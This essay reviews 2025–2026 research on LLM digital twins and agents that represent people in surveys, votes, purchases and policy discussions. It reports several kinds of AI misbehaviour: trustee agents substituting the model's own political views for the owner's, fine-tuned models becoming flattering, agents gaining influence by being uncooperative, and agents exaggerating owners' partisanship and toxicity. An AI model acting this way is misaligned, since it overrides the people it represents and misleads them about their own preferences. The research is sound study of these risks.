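Some researchers want to use digital twins so that they can survey fewer people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) introduces the term "statistical substitutability" for the extent to which twins can reduce the number of people surveyed while keeping the conclusions valid.

Suppose a council wants to know how much residents would pay, on average, for a quiet street, and it has a twin of every resident. The twins' average answer is £40. The council also asks some of the residents themselves, and their answers are on average £12 lower than those of their own twins. Subtracting this difference from £40 gives a corrected estimate of £28. The correction removes any error that the twins share, however large.

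What matters is whether the twins can tell which residents would pay more than others. Let r be the correlation between the twins' answers and the residents' answers, σ the standard deviation of the residents' answers, and n the number of residents the council asks. If the council gives the twins' answers the best possible weight, and there are far more twins than people asked, then

variance of the estimate = (1 − r²) × σ² / n.

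Without twins, the variance would be σ²/n, so twins reduce the number of people the council has to ask by a fraction r². At the Columbia correlation of 0.20, the reduction is 4%, so 960 people with twins would give as precise an estimate as 1,000 without. At the German correlation of 0.59, about 650 people would be enough.

The formula describes the best case, because a small survey can't determine the right weight precisely. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies with the Twin-2K-500 participants. They also added a study of how partisans think the other side sees them, in which a person's party should be a strong clue. They found that twins could reproduce average results but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Newer models and richer personal information improved some measures, but did not reliably reduce the number of people needed.

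As with corrections for hypothetical bias, an estimate that is right for the council can still be wrong for an individual owner.

### Predicting votes

Voting seems a good use for these agents, because people face far more decisions than they have time to study. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes agents that would vote on behalf of shareholders. It cites a 2023 study by Small and colleagues, in which language models used a person's earlier votes on policy statements to predict how that person would vote on new ones. The predictions were accurate and well calibrated, meaning the models' stated confidence closely matched how often they were right.

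*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) analyses an online experiment from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Its 267 participants made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned several language models on the choices of half the participants and tested them on those of the other half. The best model predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, against 50% for guessing.

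Most of the models also did better than a rule predicting that people always prefer the policies of their own side's candidate. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's policies and one that was not his, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model was right at least 80% of the time. The models also correctly predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same candidate, for which the rule makes no prediction.

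Although the agents were described as "personalised", their prompts contained demographic facts and political orientation but none of the person's own earlier choices. Because the models trained on other people's choices among the same 67 policies, they may have learned which policies were generally popular. The study is good evidence that party labels leave out a lot of what people want from government, but it doesn't show how well an agent could learn one voter's opinions from that voter's record. The models were also more accurate for liberal and university-educated participants, and the Columbia twins were similarly more accurate for educated participants.

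An agent might have to argue in a discussion as well as vote. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that a representative need not say exactly what the person would have said, as long as the group's decision turns out equally well for everyone involved. Whether an agent meets this standard depends on which decisions are included. An agent's wrong vote doesn't change the result if a measure passes by 80 votes to 20, but it could decide a close vote.

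How an agent argues can affect the outcome even when its information is correct. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget between priorities. Agents instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative gained more influence over the final budget.

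The researchers then had 746 real people try three ways of setting a budget. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when participants joined the discussion themselves, 6.9 when an agent interviewed and then represented them, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and decided alone. Participants generally felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but their satisfaction doesn't prove that it did. They also changed their preferred budgets by about 15 percentage points after taking part in a discussion, so an agent that accurately repeated what someone said in the earlier interview could defend a position that person no longer held.

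### Copying the vote or serving the voter

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether a representative should be a delegate, who votes as constituents would, or a trustee, who votes for what they judge to be in constituents' interests. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in 1774, telling the voters of Bristol that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". James Madison described representative government as the delegation of power to a few elected citizens, and warned that enlightened statesmen would not always be in charge.

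*From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction between delegates and trustees to AI agents. Most tests score an agent as a delegate, by how well it matches what the person said. The case for a trustee is that people can be short-sighted or misinformed, and a language model may know more than they do about the effects of a policy.

To compare the two, the researchers had language models vote on behalf of 100 fictional Americans. A model acting as a delegate predicted how the person would vote. A model acting as a trustee estimated how much the person would benefit from each option. In one version, it gave each option a short-term score and a long-term score, which the researchers combined as follows:

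value of an option = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score.

Suppose a trustee is voting on the quiet-street scheme for the tenant. The trustee scores a yes vote at 40 in the short term, because of the monthly fee, and 70 in the long term, because of better sleep. It scores a no vote at 60 and 50. The options tie when α, the weight on the short-term score, is 0.5, so the trustee votes yes if α is lower and no if it is higher. Choosing α requires a normative assumption about how much the tenant's future should count.

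When the trustees gave most weight to the long term, they moved closer to expert opinion on questions where experts largely agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100%. But on questions that depend on values, trustees also moved towards the answers the models gave when they weren't representing anyone. Support for increasing immigration, for example, rose from 59% to 92%.

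The change was greatest for fictional Republicans. On contested questions, delegates for Republicans agreed with the model's own opinion 19% of the time, compared with 62% for trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% with delegates to 86% with trustees. A Republican who chose a trustee might therefore get an agent that often voted like a Democrat and explained those votes as being in the voter's interest.

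The experiment used models from around 2024, and newer ones may rely less on their own opinions. A language model also invented the voters, so the experiment can't show that either kind of agent served anyone well. Agreement with experts is only a rough substitute for a voter's interests. Someone may accept everything climate scientists say about emissions and still vote against a restriction because it would close the factory where they work.

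Delegates are easier to test than trustees because a tester can compare their votes with the owner's. To check a trustee, the tester would need to know what was good for the owner, perhaps decades later. Fulay and colleagues say that if an agent departs from its owner's stated views, this should at least be explicit. An agent could, for example, plan to vote as its owner would but warn them beforehand when it expects them to regret the vote. The owner would then make the final decision, which would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

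## Experiments that build an agent for each participant

A person can tell an agent in writing what they want, or make a few choices and let the agent infer their preferences. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) built both kinds of agent for each of 267 people and tested which one better predicted that person's next choices.

### Telling an agent and showing it

Each participant first chose between two lotteries 13 times. With those choices still on the screen, they wrote an instruction telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made 13 new choices, without knowing that the researchers would use these to grade the agents. One agent received only the earlier choices, and the other received only the instruction. To pay each participant a bonus, the researchers randomly picked one choice from the participant's new choices and those the agents had made for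 them, then played the chosen lottery for real money. Participants therefore had a reason to choose carefully and to write a useful instruction.

| Basis for the prediction | New choices matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instruction | 71% |
| An instruction that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| A simple economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

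Guessing would match 50%, and an agent that knew nothing about the person scored well over halfway from there to the best score, partly because some lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives. Compared with that agent, one given the person's choices scored nine points higher and one given the instruction scored six points higher. An agent given just two of the choices did as well as the one given the instruction.

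The economic model describes each person with two numbers, one for their dislike of risk and one for how precisely they choose, and uses the same logit rule as the burger example. It did about as well as the language model, so the task required little more than a good estimate of each person's dislike of risk.

An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, covered 147 people and ran the agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its averages were almost the same, at 75% for choices and 71% for instructions, and its other results help explain the gap. Predictions based on people's instructions were right only 69% of the time, even for the 13 choices those people were looking at as they wrote. Claude wrote better instructions from the same choices. Written instructions could therefore convey most of the information in the choices, but people left some of it out.

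How much an AI can help depends on the model. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, agents built from people's choices still did better than agents built from instructions, but by a smaller margin. The instructions GPT-5.4 wrote were no better than those people wrote.

### Choices that are hard to put into words

Some of the questions were versions of a puzzle associated with the economist Maurice Allais. One pair offered:

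- $3 for certain
- an 80% chance of $4

Another pair offered:

- a 25% chance of $3
- a 20% chance of $4

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, multiplies the value of each prize to the person by the chance of winning it. Let u be that value, with u = 0 for winning nothing. Someone who takes the certain $3 must have

u($3) > 0.8 × u($4).

Dividing both sides by four gives

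0.25 × u($3) > 0.2 × u($4),

so the same person should take the 25% chance of $3 in the second pair. In practice, many people take the certain $3 in the first pair and the 20% chance of $4 in the second.

Few people would think to put this in an instruction. "Play it safe" predicts only their first choice, and "go for the bigger prize" predicts only their second. A record of both choices at least shows the agent that the person treats certain outcomes differently from uncertain ones.

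In the April version, 24% of participants showed none of the four Allais-type patterns that the first set of questions could reveal. The two agents predicted these people about equally well. With each additional pattern, the match rate fell by about two points for the agent given choices and about four points for the agent given the instruction.

Carelessness can also produce these patterns. Someone who chose at random would show two of the four on average, because the researchers counted reversals in either direction. But random choices in the test would push both agents' accuracy towards 50% and narrow the gap between them. The gap widened instead, which suggests that the choices contained real information that the instructions left out.

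### Picking the better agent

The agent given choices did better for 46% of people, the agent given the instruction did better for a little over a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. A test of 13 questions could produce this split by chance, so it doesn't show that some people's instructions represent their preferences better than their choices do. In the April version, the two agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions. If choices had the same three-point advantage for everybody and the disagreements were independent of one another, the expected split would be about 47% for choices, 31% for instructions and 22% ties, which is close to the observed split.

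Before they saw the new lotteries, participants had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Only 56% picked the one that did better for them, which is not significantly more than chance. Leaving out ties, about 63% would have been right if everyone had picked the agent that had been given choices.

Luck made a perfect record impossible, but participants' expectations were also wrong on average. In the April version, participants who chose the agent with their instruction expected it to do 7 points better than the other agent, but it did 4 points worse. When they explained their decision, 77% mentioned how capable the AI was and only 50% mentioned their own ability to communicate.

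Claude matched 72% when given both the choices and the instruction, less than with the choices alone. When the two implied different lotteries, Claude followed the instruction 66% of the time, although following the choices would have been right more often. GPT-5.4 followed the choices in 48% of these cases, compared with Claude's 34%, and did about as well as it had with the choices alone.

Ellis and Huang give a safety argument for putting instructions first. An owner who writes "never gamble with my savings" would want the agent to obey, whatever their old choices suggest. A developer may therefore have to accept some loss of accuracy to get an agent that follows instructions.

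### What paid lotteries can show about passive records

This is good evidence that an agent can learn more from its owner's choices than from the owner's description. The choices had real stakes, the test used new questions, and the researchers compared both agents with one that had no information about the person. But the choices were very different from a passive record.

Participants knew that their choices would instruct an agent, so those choices were answers given on request. Each record also included both options with their exact prizes and odds, whereas a lease doesn't list the flats the tenant turned down. The researchers had picked the 13 questions to cover everything from obvious choices to Allais puzzles, while a year of grocery orders may contain hundreds of purchases and never show what the shopper would give up to get something better.

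The test also closely resembled the training data. One of the first 13 questions offered a choice between a lottery paying $3.85 or $1.90 and one paying $4.70 or $0.80. The test repeated this question with every prize ten times as large. An agent that learns from grocery orders and then has to choose a flat would not have training data so similar to its task.

The session took about half an hour, so participants' preferences had little time to change. Ellis and Huang add that they designed their lotteries to leave out temptation and the wish to look good, which are common reasons people act differently from what they say. Outside the laboratory, either could make records or instructions less reliable, so the advantage of choices over instructions might grow or disappear.

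### What people ask for and what they reward

Ratings of AI answers are a more natural record of what people like. In the PRISM data set, collected in late 2023, participants first scored how important qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them in an AI assistant. They then held about six conversations each, rating up to four models' answers to the same opening message in each one. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people.

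Length was the feature most strongly associated with high ratings, and the survey of priorities had not asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher on a scale from 1 to 100. Answers with lists and headings also tended to get higher ratings, and refusals tended to get lower ones.

People's stated priorities were informative about their ratings, although the researchers' crude text measures did not show this. People who said a quality mattered more to them gave higher ratings to models that other participants had judged strong on that quality. But when the researchers used a measurable feature of the text to stand for each quality, such as the density of numbers and names for factuality, these people did not, on average, give that feature significantly more weight. A developer who finds that an owner's words and actions disagree should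 first check whether the measure is at fault.

Specific requests better predicted how much weight people gave to length. People who had asked for shorter answers in their comments on earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. By the same logic, the tenant's agent might learn more from the comment "this flat is too far from the station" than from a slider marked "convenience".

Personal information did not help much in predicting individual ratings. A model trained on everybody's ratings picked the higher-rated of two answers 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 points, whereas using a better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points.

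However, people differed in how much weight they gave to length. The weights averaged 0.23 on the researchers' scale, with a standard deviation between people of 0.17. If they follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers. Six conversations were too few to identify these people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from each half of their conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.

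### Fine-tuning a model to one person

Two years after the original study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the participants to test models personalised with their own earlier data. Each person talked to four models at once without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. A second version was fine-tuned on everyone's ratings, and a third on the same ratings with an added component for the individual. The fourth was a generic Llama model, in some cases a larger one, with a description of the person in its prompt.

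| Model | Preferred after the first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned for the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points |
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 points |

Three-quarters of the gain from personalised fine-tuning therefore came without any personalisation. Adding the description made the results worse, apparently because the models given it wrote the shortest answers. A current model might make better use of a description, so this result is stronger evidence about small models from 2024 than about prompting in general.

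Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and more likely to behave like a friend. People rewarded both traits, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for answer length. An agent trained on its owner's ratings could therefore learn to please the owner in the moment without learning what they would endorse on reflection.

The experiment also recorded two kinds of behaviour that resemble a passive record: which model people wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one. These signals matched the person's stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four models. People's ratings and the most they said they would pay for each model agreed on the favourite 72% of the time. How much someone writes to a model is an ambiguous signal, since people may write more to one that keeps misunderstanding them,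 but a company could easily collect it and interpret it as approval.

Participants were also less comfortable with this kind of inference. On average, they rated the acceptability of methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics at 53 out of 100, compared with 74 for methods that use explicit ratings or statements.

The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and their descriptions of their values and of the AI they wanted. After reading the person's four real conversations, the simulated participant picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time. When it held its own conversations instead, it picked the person's favourite 32.3% of the time. Participants' own ratings and rankings, given in the same sitting, agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

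But the simulated participants' overall ranking of the four models was almost identical to that of the real participants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but the digital twins of the Twin-2K-500 participants also reproduced averages better than differences between people.

### The same route for different reasons

An agent can also match its owner's choice without sharing the owner's reasons. In *My Digital Twin Walks the City* (2026), Izquierdo Garcia, Ureña-Pliego and colleagues paired 30 people with personal agents and had both navigate the same streets using the same photographs. At each junction, the person and the agent each chose a route and tagged what they had seen that led to the choice. The agents were built from interviews about how people get around and why they choose their routes, according to MIT Media Lab's *Leticia Izquierdo presents "My Digital Twin Walks the City" at DIS 2026*.

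The researchers measured agreement on routes with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The agents scored 0.377. If every junction had offered two equally popular routes, this score would correspond to about 69% agreement, compared with 50% by chance.

To compare the reasons a person and their agent gave, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags the two shared divided by the number of different tags they used in total. For example, if a person tags lighting, trees and traffic while the agent tags trees and shops, they share one tag out of four and score 0.25. The average was 0.24, and in 49% of decisions the person and the agent had no reason in common. The agents also gave too little weight to safety.

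An agent that makes the same choice as a person for a different reason can be wrong when circumstances change. Suppose someone takes a certain street because it is well lit, and their agent recommends it because of the trees. The agent will be right until the street lights fail. A test that uses only daytime photographs would not reveal the problem.

Low agreement on reasons doesn't prove that the agent is wrong, though. People often misjudge what influenced them, and they might tag the same junction differently a week later, so testers should compare the 0.24 with people's own consistency. They should also compare the 0.377 with the result for an agent that has no personal information. *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) had language models judge 50 photographs of city streets. Models given invented personas agreed with people's pooled judgements less than models given none. On one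 two-way judgement, kappa was 0.62 with personas and 0.73 without. The study tested agreement with a group, so personal detail could still help to predict an individual's judgements, but testers can't assume that it does.

### Trusting an agent one helped to design

Owners could check and correct their agents themselves. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in Britain, who helped design agents to represent them on household energy. Each person completed a survey about their values, personality and home, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of them. In an interview of about an hour, they corrected the description and added what they thought the agent should know; one said they "would rather be cold and have beautiful windows".

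The participants then answered three questions about energy policy and services and looked at their agent's answers. If the agent had misrepresented them, their comments were added to its description and it answered again. Some agents needed very specific corrections. For example, they kept supporting cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households until the description stated that the participant preferred other kinds of help.

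Ten of the 12 later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Some thought the agent expressed their views better than they could.

The results were less favourable in a separate check, where the participants and their agents independently answered questions about new situations. Agreement ranged from almost none for some people to complete for others. Like the agents built from the Dutch panel, these did best where people mostly agreed with one another. The agents' answers were more alike than the participants' and more decisive. When asked whether they supported or opposed something, some people chose "neither", but no agent did. When a question called for a number, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale.

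Some of the agents' errors were in the same direction. One question was about slowing the charging of electric cars when renewable power was scarce. Whenever a person and their agent disagreed, the agent supported the idea and the person opposed it. The people worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents focused on the benefits to the electricity grid. Participants could not have noticed this pattern by looking only at their own agents.

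Fell calls the process that produced the participants' confidence an "overtrust engine". The interview tested each agent on a few questions and then repaired it on those same questions, so most people finished having seen it succeed, with no held-out questions to check it against. Fell suggests that their confidence also came from people's tendency to accept vague descriptions as personal ones, to value things they helped to make, and to like flattering accounts of themselves.

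Participants also changed their answers towards those of their agents. One participant had opposed the automatic control of appliances but, after reading their agent's answer, decided that they really objected to control by an outside company. The agent may have helped them work out their preference, as Rothschild hoped agents could, or it may have persuaded them. Which of these happened could not be determined from the interview. In either case, the agent appeared more accurate because the participant had changed their answer.

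The study shows that someone can strongly approve of an agent that often answers differently from them, but 12 people are too few to show how common this is. Fell chose the participants for variety, and even in a random sample, ten out of 12 strongly approving would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52% to 98%. No comparison group received agents without helping to design them, so the study can't show that taking part in the design caused people's trust. Some of the disagreement may also come from people answering unfamiliar questions inconsistently, which Fell did not measure.

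*Tailored to you* (2026) found that after five days, people whose AI model remembered summaries of their earlier conversations were slightly more willing to accept plausible suggestions than people with a control model, by 0.17 standard deviations. If the scores followed bell curves, a random person from the memory group would be more accepting than a random person from the control group about 55% of the time. This is evidence that personalisation can make people more willing to go along with a model, and it doesn't depend on the model being right about them.

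### How to test an agent that its owner likes

An owner's approval is therefore not evidence that an agent is accurate. The tenant might agree with the description "you value quiet, but you are careful with money" whether the agent would bid £25 or £60.

Approval is still worth measuring because people won't use an agent they dislike, and because owners can catch factual errors that nobody else would notice. Measuring accuracy requires held-out questions, which the owner should answer before seeing the agent's answers. Some should cover situations that didn't come up during the agent's design, such as car charging in Fell's study.

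The tester can also show owners some answers from a stranger's agent without saying whose they are. If owners approve of 85% of their own agent's answers and 80% of the stranger's, most of their approval does not come from personalisation.

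## Tests of whether more data improves the agent

An agent that fails a fair test might just need more data, but "more data" can mean four different things. For the tenant on the noisy road, it could mean another year of the same searches and rent payments, or records from other situations, such as a month in a quiet flat. It could also mean a different kind of evidence, such as the answer to a question or the result of a paid trial. Finally, it could mean data about other tenants. Each of these reduces some errors but not others.

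### Longer histories

Several models' predictions on OmniBehavior did not improve when the models received more of a user's log. Tests with invented users can help explain why, because the test designers control what the extra text contains.

*Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) started with about 2,000 short descriptions of invented people. A language model wrote out each person's preferences and requirements, then kept extending the text. Each person made a vague request, and the model being tested had to choose which of five responses best reflected what the person wanted. The wrong responses left out a requirement, ignored the person's background, invented a detail or were badly organised.

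| Percentage correct, by length of text in tokens | 1,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 76.8 | 68.2 | 58.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.1 | 57.0 | 63.6 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.4 | 58.9 | 57.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 48.4 | 37.1 | 38.4 | 38.1 |

Each of the two longest lengths had only 156 questions, so those scores have a margin of error of about 8 points, and some of the ups and downs may be chance. The overall drop for the first three models is too large to be chance. But the added text was mostly other material surrounding the relevant facts, so the test measures how well a model finds what it needs in a long history. It doesn't measure how much the model would learn from more relevant records.

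Gu suggests that the cause is the way these models divide their attention. A model gives every token in the prompt a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose 20 tokens are relevant and each gets 50 times the weight of an irrelevant one. With n irrelevant tokens,

share of attention on relevant tokens = (20 × 50) / (20 × 50 + n).

The relevant tokens' share of the total weight is 50% with 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 0.8% with 128,000. Gu proves that this share shrinks towards zero as the text grows if the relevant tokens keep the same advantage, but a better model could increase that advantage. The weights depend exponentially on an underlying score, so raising the relevant tokens' scores by about 4.9 would make up for 128 times as much irrelevant text. The proof helps explain why long prompts are difficult, but it doesn't imply that every future model will fail on them.

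In *Towards Natural Personalization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) also found that models did worse as histories grew. The relevant information about each of their 100 invented users took up 2,000 to 3,000 tokens, and they padded it with as much as 245,000 tokens of unrelated chat. They suspect that multiple-choice questions make models look better than they are. If a person dislikes something, the three wrong options may all contain it, so a model can pick the odd one out without knowing the preference.

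Extra records can fail to help even in a short prompt. For *PACIFIC*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro answer four-option questions on behalf of invented people. It got 38% right with no information about the person. With five recorded preferences that reflected a mixture of personality traits, it got 61.5% right, and with 25 it got 59.5%. The last two scores differ by only eight questions out of 400, so the extra preferences may not have reduced accuracy, but they did not visibly improve it.

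Five preferences that reflected the same personality trait as the correct answer raised the score to 99.25%. The researchers had built the questions around these traits, so real choices would be much harder to predict from personality. Still, which preferences were used mattered far more in this test than how many.

Tests on real people's posts gave similarly mixed results. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had four models read the Facebook posts of 125 people and complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate. For the six people with the longest collections of posts, the researchers then gave GPT-4 increasing amounts of each collection. Its error fell in some cases, stayed level or fluctuated in others, and sometimes grew. Six people are too few to settle whether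 more data helps, and GPT-4 dates from 2023.

The same study shows how an average can hide poor personalisation. GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, but it was about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. We would expect this pattern from a model that gives everyone a fairly high openness score.

### When tastes change

Older records can make an agent worse if it treats them as current. Suppose the amount the tenant would pay for quiet rises by £1 every month, and the tenant's monthly answers have random errors with a standard deviation of £5. One agent predicts next month's figure by averaging all the answers, and another by fitting a straight line through them.

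| Monthly answers | Typical error from averaging | Typical error from fitting a trend |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | £3.74 | £5.24 |
| 10 | £5.72 | £3.42 |
| 20 | £10.56 | £2.32 |

With five answers, averaging works better because a trend fitted to so few noisy figures is unreliable. With 20, the trend is fairly accurate, while the average is badly out of date. The extra data therefore improves the agent that fits a trend but makes the agent that averages worse. The trend-fitting agent does well here only because the tenant's preference changes at a steady rate.

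In *LATTE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to book reviews. Their program represents each of a person's past reviews as a list of numbers, predicts the next list in the sequence, and passes the prediction to a language model that writes the person's next review. They tested it on 500 readers who had each written at least 100 reviews, and scored the overlap between the generated and real reviews from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.251 with 16 past reviews to 0.278 with all of them. A version that averaged the past reviews improved less, from 0.235 to 0.247.

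This is the best evidence here that a longer history can help, and it comes from real people. But the score counts shared sequences of words, so a program could get better at imitating how someone writes about books without getting better at predicting which book they would buy.

### Agents that exaggerate their owners

Additional records can also make an agent more consistent than the person it represents. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents for 1,186 people who had posted on X about the 2024 American election. Each agent replied to a post that its user had answered, so the researchers could compare the two replies. One version of each agent received only a score for the user's political leaning, while the other received the user's name, biography and 30 of their posts.

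When DeepSeek's model simulated Republican users, about 45% of its replies supported their side when it was given the score alone, and 95% did when it was given the posts. The posts made it much worse at representing neutral users, with the neutral share of its replies to other people's posts falling from 71% to 13%.

The agents also overused the most noticeable features of political posts. About 4% of the users' own posts contained a hashtag and 13% contained an emoji, but the Mistral agents used each in roughly half or more of their replies. An automatic classifier rated about 5% of the users' replies as toxic, and Google's models exceeded that rate when they were given the users' posts. Most models' replies tended to be more toxic than the typical post they were given from the same user.

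The experiment's design may explain part of this. The prompt told the agents that the biography reflected the user's ideology and should guide their replies, and all the posts came from a data set about the election. The two versions also received different kinds of information, so the study can't show whether 30 posts produce more exaggeration than ten. But a preference agent could fail in the same way. If the tenant complains about the vans in a few emails, the agent might treat a moderate dislike of noise as the tenant's main concern and bid too much for quiet.

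### Getting more from the same answers

Developers can sometimes improve an agent by giving it less data. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) used the Twin-2K-500 survey to predict whether people would buy particular products at particular prices. A language model first read the purchase questions and suggested six traits that might affect the answers. The researchers then predicted the purchases of 20 people with and without the evidence for each trait, and kept the two traits that improved the predictions, which were restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands. They needed only seven survey questions to measure both.

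In a test on 30 other people and 20 other products, GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, was right 57.3% of the time with a person's full survey and 62.3% with the selected answers and a rule for using them. The same people had answered questions about these products twice. Measured against their second answers, accuracy rose from 55.8% with the full survey to 62.6% with the selected answers and rule. The larger GPT-5.4 did not do significantly better with the full survey than the small model did with the selected answers and rule.

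People gave the same answer on both occasions 85% of the time, so the agent's 62% was well short of their own consistency. Always giving the more common answer might do as well as the agent, depending on how often people said yes. Selection also doesn't fully explain the result, because the rule used the purchase answers of 20 other people.

Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, reorganised each person's survey answers into a three-part profile of their background, how they make decisions, and what they value. Across 100 people with 120 answers each, the profile raised accuracy over the full survey by 1.27 percentage points for GPT-5.4 nano and 1.19 for GPT-5.4 mini, or about one and a half more correct answers per person.

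Most of the gain came from the part on values, which covered budgets, attitudes to risk and what people had said they would pay. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly when Ye and colleagues added the part on decision-making, or when they told the model that wrote the profiles to infer as much as it could, including how far to trust the person's account of themselves. The profiles did better partly because 40 of the 120 answers were about purchases. When Ye and colleagues gave each of the survey's 17 tasks equal weight, only GPT-5.4 mini's gain over the full survey remained significant.

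### Records from other situations

An agent built from records of its owner in only one setting can't separate the owner's preferences from the effects of that setting. More weeks of records from the shop that always listed a decoy, for example, would not have helped. Records from varied situations should be more useful, but the available tests mostly vary the subject matter of the records rather than the situation, and use invented people.

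Zhao and colleagues ran one such test on PrefEval, an existing set of questions about invented users. For each question, they gave the model only preferences about other subjects and withheld the preference that would directly answer it.

| Information given | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Five preferences reflecting mixed personality traits | 67.5% |
| Five preferences reflecting the relevant trait | 82.5% |
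| The same five, plus two that didn't match | 72.9% |

A preference about holidays can apparently help a model choose a restaurant if both reflect a broader trait, such as a dislike of crowds. But more than half of the gain appeared even with the mixed preferences. This may be because PrefEval's questions are designed so that the ordinary answer is usually wrong. Reading about any unusual preferences may lead a model to avoid the ordinary answer, which would raise its score even if it learned nothing about the individual.

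A stronger test would use real people's choices in a new situation. For example, researchers could train one agent on 200 purchases from a single shop and another on 50 purchases from each of four shops, then test both on purchases from a fifth. Both agents would have the same number of records, so any difference in performance would come from the variety of the records.

### Data about other people

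Other people's records can show how much of a person's behaviour is specific to that person. Suppose someone gives one film 3 stars and another 4, while other viewers give them averages of 2 and 4.5. This person seems to prefer the second film, but they liked the first more than the average viewer did and the second less.

Li and colleagues made the same kind of adjustment to reviews. In their model, a review reflects the book, the reader and random variation. Subtracting other readers' reviews of the same book removes the book's part and leaves the difference between this reader and the others. Subtracting an equally weighted average of 16 other readers' reviews adds only about 6% to the random variation. On Amazon book reviews, the overlap score was 0.226 without the adjustment, 0.265 with it, and 0.238 when the reader was compared with random people instead of people who had reviewed the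 same book.

This kind of data helps the agent interpret its owner's records. It can also make an agent look personalised when it has mainly learned what everyone likes, as with the fine-tuned models in PRISM-X.

### Choosing the next question

An agent can also look for evidence that would distinguish between its explanations. Suppose the tenant has stayed on the noisy road for two years, and the agent considers three explanations equally likely: the tenant does not mind noise, minds it but lacks the money for a deposit, or wrongly believes that every quiet flat costs more.

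To compare possible questions, the agent can calculate how much information each answer is expected to provide:

expected information = uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if the agent knew the true explanation.

The uncertainty in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer. A yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has an uncertainty of one bit.

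| Question | Doesn't mind noise | Lacks a deposit | Thinks quiet costs more | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will you pay next month's rent? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 bits |
| Would you move to a quiet flat at the same rent if you needed no deposit? | No | Yes | Yes | 0.92 bits |
| If a quiet flat came up at the same rent, would you take it, stay, or want it but be unable to pay the deposit? | Stay | Unable to pay | Take it | 1.58 bits |

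The agent learns nothing from another month of rent records, just as it learns nothing from the first question, because all three explanations predict the same payment. A truthful answer to the third question shows which explanation is correct.

Real answers are less reliable, and if the tenant answered the second question wrongly one time in ten, the expected information from that question would fall from 0.92 to 0.48 bits. The answers are also hypothetical, so the agent may need a real offer to learn what price the tenant would accept. The most informative question is not always worth asking. If the quiet-street scheme costs £200 a month and the tenant couldn't pay that under any of the three explanations, the agent can decline it without asking anything.

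This method can only choose between explanations that are among the agent's candidates and that predict different answers. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, because answering a question is also behaviour, so the agent still has to assume that people's answers usually reflect what they want.

### Shoppers who don't yet know what they want

A well-chosen question doesn't help the agent if its owner can't answer it. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides product features into three groups. People can usually say what price they want to pay. They may need to see examples before they know which neckline they like, and an explanation of how two fabrics differ before they can prefer one.

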